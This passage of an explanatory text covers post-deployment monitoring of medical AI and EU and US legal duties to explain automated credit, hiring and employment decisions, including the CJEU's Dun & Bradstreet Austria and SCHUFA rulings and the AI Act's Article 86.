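Testing also has to continue after the system goes into use. Gommers and colleagues published their results more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and those results apply to version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that installs a later version can first test it on old mammograms with known outcomes. That test would show whether the update is bad, but not whether radiologists have changed how they respond to the AI. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 per cent of its results, a manager should talk to them.

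Later monitoring can make a successful warning system look less accurate than it is. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital's records will show a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this by first running a new model for some months with its warnings hidden from staff and comparing those warnings with what happens to patients. Once staff can see the warnings, the hospital needs a comparison group of patients without them, and doctors who have come to rely on the warnings may refuse to withhold them.

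## Court rulings and legal duties to explain

A trial can show that a lending model is accurate, but a customer who is refused a loan can't learn from it why she was refused. In the European Union, she may have a legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decides how national courts must interpret EU law, spelled out much of that right in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract.

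### A contract for €10 a month

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as set out in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

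Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, and the City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The council decided that the company had done its duty, even though it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then challenged the council's decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

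More seriously, that court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. So besides being vague, the explanation seemed to describe a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

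### What the explanation has to contain

Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the introduction that guides how courts read the binding articles. The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the law. Article 22 lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and express their point of view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. The court therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result.

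The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the system is complicated, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

With the two-unit lending network, a bank could truthfully send a refused applicant the exact formula, max(0, income − debt) − 2 · max(0, debt − 2), but few customers could use it. She would understand a letter saying that the bank gives income and debt equal weight, but that would be false. The CJEU suggested telling applicants how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 4 would learn that the bank had used her income and debt, and would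 have approved her with a debt of 2. The CJEU said only that a national court could find such information sufficiently clear, so counterfactuals are optional.

The words "actually applied" seem to require explanations to be faithful to the model. At least for the GDPR, the judgment counts against the claim in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) that legal rights to explanation are weak because they do not require this. The CJEU said that if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real one. But the judgment sets no standard of accuracy, so a court could still have to decide whether a LIME explanation that imitates the model well in most nearby cases describes the principles the bank actually applied.

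CK also wanted to verify what the company told her. The CJEU confirmed that she can see the data the company holds about her and check that they are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list of other scores. She could therefore detect an error in her recorded address more easily than an error in the company's stated reason.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance with such a rule. A company that wants to keep information secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

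This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend, because different audiences can receive different information and the company does not make the final decision. Like other forms of disclosure, it does little about complexity. The authority also sees nothing until someone asks for an explanation and pursues the matter.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Many lenders buy a score from an agency and then make the decision themselves, so both the lender and the agency could claim that the article does not apply to them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided.

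The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for the ruling. First, according to the German court that referred the case, a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, customers would otherwise lose their protection. The bank could tell them little about the score because it had not calculated it, and the agency could say that it had not made the decision.

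The ruling does not set a percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 customers with a low score, the score has probably determined the outcome, even if an officer signs every letter. If the bank refuses 600, the officers seem to be using other information. A lender can calculate its refusal rate for low-scoring customers from its own records. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of the women with the highest AI scores, so those scores would be hard to call decisions.

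A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by giving its officers real discretion. That fits the purpose of the law, but officers who are worse at the task than the software may make more mistakes than the software would make alone, as people in the experiments usually did. Some customers would gain an officer who listens to them, but others might get a wrong decision where the software would have been right.

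The SCHUFA ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 has exceptions, including for decisions that a contract requires or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The law firm Michalsons reports that the CJEU returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied.

### Three European duties

Besides the GDPR, two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers checks on whether a consumer can repay a loan and applies from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

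| | Applies when | The person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
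| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person considers the effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Suppose a bank officer reads a customer's file, treats an automated score as one consideration among several, and refuses her a consumer loan. The GDPR's duty to explain probably does not apply, because the officer made a real decision, but the Consumer Credit Directive's does, because automated processing was involved. The directive also lets the customer express her point of view and ask for a review. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after looking at an AI ranking, the directive does not apply and the GDPR's duty may not either, but Article 86 of the AI Act could still entitle the applicant to learn what part the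 ranking played.

The duties also fall on different organisations. In CK's case, the scoring company had to explain its score. Under the directive, the lender must explain the assessment. Under Article 86, the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, even if a supplier built it. A bank that buys a model therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide the information needed for an explanation.

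The directive's wording allows several readings. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) lists what the "logic" of a credit assessment might mean. The meanings range from the bare fact that the bank used AI to the complete formula, and include how much each factor counts across all customers and how much each counted for the customer in question. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required only the weights across all customers, whereas the CJEU's adviser in the SCHUFA case also wanted the weights for the individual customer.

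Overall weights can mislead the person who receives them. In Górski's example, income might carry half the weight in the model overall, but credit history might decide a particular case. Since the court in *Dun & Bradstreet* referred to a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, overall weights alone may no longer satisfy the GDPR. The directive uses similar language, so courts will probably look to GDPR rulings when they interpret it.

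### Whether Article 86 already applies

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's main duties were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, a date that older guides still give. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

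Article 86 does not seem to have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If that description is complete, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the delayed section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A company could argue that no listed system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet. A person harmed by an AI system could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that lawmakers would have named Article 86 in the delay if they had meant to postpone it. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, an organisation that uses AI for recruitment would be safer preparing explanations now.

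Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For credit scoring, Górski concludes that lenders should look to the Consumer Credit Directive instead. That seems right for most consumer loans once the directive applies, although the phrase "to the extent" could support an argument that Article 86 fills any gaps.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

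The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they take away certain things, such as a job under contract. Teachers relied on this rule in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Their employer, a public school district in Texas, used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores, because the software compared teachers with one another.

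The federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. It did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if a public body's secret algorithm prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the body from using it that way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of such scores while nobody could verify them.

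The court rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, since the law lets public bodies use fairly crude measures. The case therefore depended on whether people could check the scores, so even an accurate model could fail the same test. The ruling is limited because it came from a single trial court before any trial, and because the constitutional rule does not bind private employers.

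A year earlier, Wisconsin's highest court had been more lenient about secrecy in a case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Górski notes that the court accepted the secrecy because the sentence had a separate rationale. The two rulings are compatible if the test is how much the decision depends on the secret score, which is also the question in the SCHUFA case.

### American credit notices and model checks

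American lenders have long had a narrower duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse them from giving reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty remained because it comes from the statute. A lender that now takes the duty less seriously has less reason to fear the CFPB, but it could still lose in court.

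These notices contain less than the CJEU requires. The official commentary on Regulation B has allowed lenders to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. It has also allowed them to choose the main reasons from a scoring system in more than one way, for example by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

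Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for the length of her credit history. People who just passed average 30 and 32, so she is 10 points behind them on income and 2 behind on history. All applicants average 35 and 50, so she is 15 behind that average on income and 20 behind on history. Income is the main reason under the first comparison, and credit history is the main reason under the second. Either answer could appear in a lawful notice. The choice of baseline had the same effect on the Shapley values for the refused applicant. This ambiguity is older than deep learning and affects even simple scorecards.

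Other American rules vary by city and state. New York City requires bias audits and notices for automated hiring tools. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027 under a law it re-enacted in May 2026.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. They asked banks to validate models by having people who did not build them challenge their assumptions, compare their predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring them. Validation is meant to inform the bank and its supervisor, and it doesn't directly help a refused customer, though she benefits if the bank finds a fault that affected her. Agencies can revise or withdraw guidance, as the CFPB did with its circulars, much more easily than a legislature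 can repeal a statute, so a bank needs to check which version is current.

### Explanations that comply but do not help

A company can obey all these laws and still send explanations that nobody can use, a result Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". When researchers showed lawyers the output of explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, but got passages of text with some words highlighted. A customer who has been refused is unlikely to understand it better. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, concluded that the methods then available did not fully meet the requirements of European law, especially on correctness.

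Górski argues that companies should justify their decisions instead. He compares a bank with a judge who consults an expert. A Polish court may follow the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its ruling merely by reporting that the expert decided. A bank that refuses a customer should likewise state the facts of the case, the rules it applied, and how these led to the refusal.

A letter justifying the decision would be much easier to read than a list of weights, and it would give the customer arguments she could dispute. But a justification need not state the real reason, so she might dispute the wrong thing. The CJEU insists on the principles "actually applied", which suggests that a justification alone is not enough, although it could accompany a faithful explanation.

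Discrimination is particularly hard to detect from the explanations a company chooses to send. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had caused the result and was irrelevant to the work.

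He would also need that particular counterfactual, and an employer could truthfully tell him instead that more experience would have been enough. Checking one characteristic at a time does not always suffice either. A model might reject a Black woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With n characteristics that each take two values, the number of combinations to test is

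2ⁿ − 1

Three characteristics give 7 combinations, and ten give 1,023. A company's software could easily test all 1,023, but no applicant would want to read that many results.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to better evidence. Its right to express a point of view could include submitting facts that the model ignored. Its right to an explanation could include trying other inputs on the model and learning whether equally good models disagree about the case. Courts have so far confirmed only parts of this reading. The CJEU's remark about varying the data gives some support for letting customers try other inputs, but *Dun & Bradstreet* does not mention disagreement between models. Training several models would cost money, and letting customers query a model could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest means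 little without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

An easier improvement would be to tell people how far they can rely on an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain statement to each explanation of what it does and does not show. A card for the refused applicant might state that a debt of 2 would have been enough with her current income, but that paying off half as much might not help. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not help her if the bank had chosen an unhelpful counterfactual.

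### Why a weak explanation can still matter

The duty to explain forces a company to commit to an account that others can check. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was nearly useless, but it contradicted the refusal, which gave the Vienna court a reason to ask what had really happened. Without a right to information, CK would have had only the refusal. A false statement to a customer can also break the law even if the decision was correct, so a company has reason to check its letters before sending them.

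Common explanation methods rarely give grounds for overturning a decision, but Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and an explanation that looks wrong may well provide it. A review by someone competent is valuable, but the customer gains nothing if the bank reruns the same model on the same data.

The reply also depends on people persisting. CK's dispute was over a phone contract worth €120 a year, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour. Most people would have gone to another phone company instead. Data protection authorities and consumer groups can pursue cases on behalf of many people, and would probably find more faults by testing a company's explanations in bulk than by waiting for individual complaints.

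Court cases can show which explanations judges accept, and sometimes how a company behaved. They are a poor guide to how companies usually behave, because only disputes reach a court, and most are brought by unusually determined people. They also don't show whether decisions improve. CK won a right to a proper explanation, but the CJEU did not decide whether she could afford the phone contract. The Houston settlement protected teachers from scores they could not check, but it did not establish whether the district then dismissed the right people.

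The Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives regulators a chance to test whether explanations and reviews correct real mistakes. They could record how many refusals customers challenge, and how many challenged refusals lenders reverse, before and after that date. They could then compare how often customers who won a reversal repay with how often other borrowers do. If lenders reversed many refusals and those customers repaid about as reliably as other borrowers, the explanations and reviews would have corrected real mistakes. If those customers defaulted far more often, lenders might only have been giving in to people who complained.
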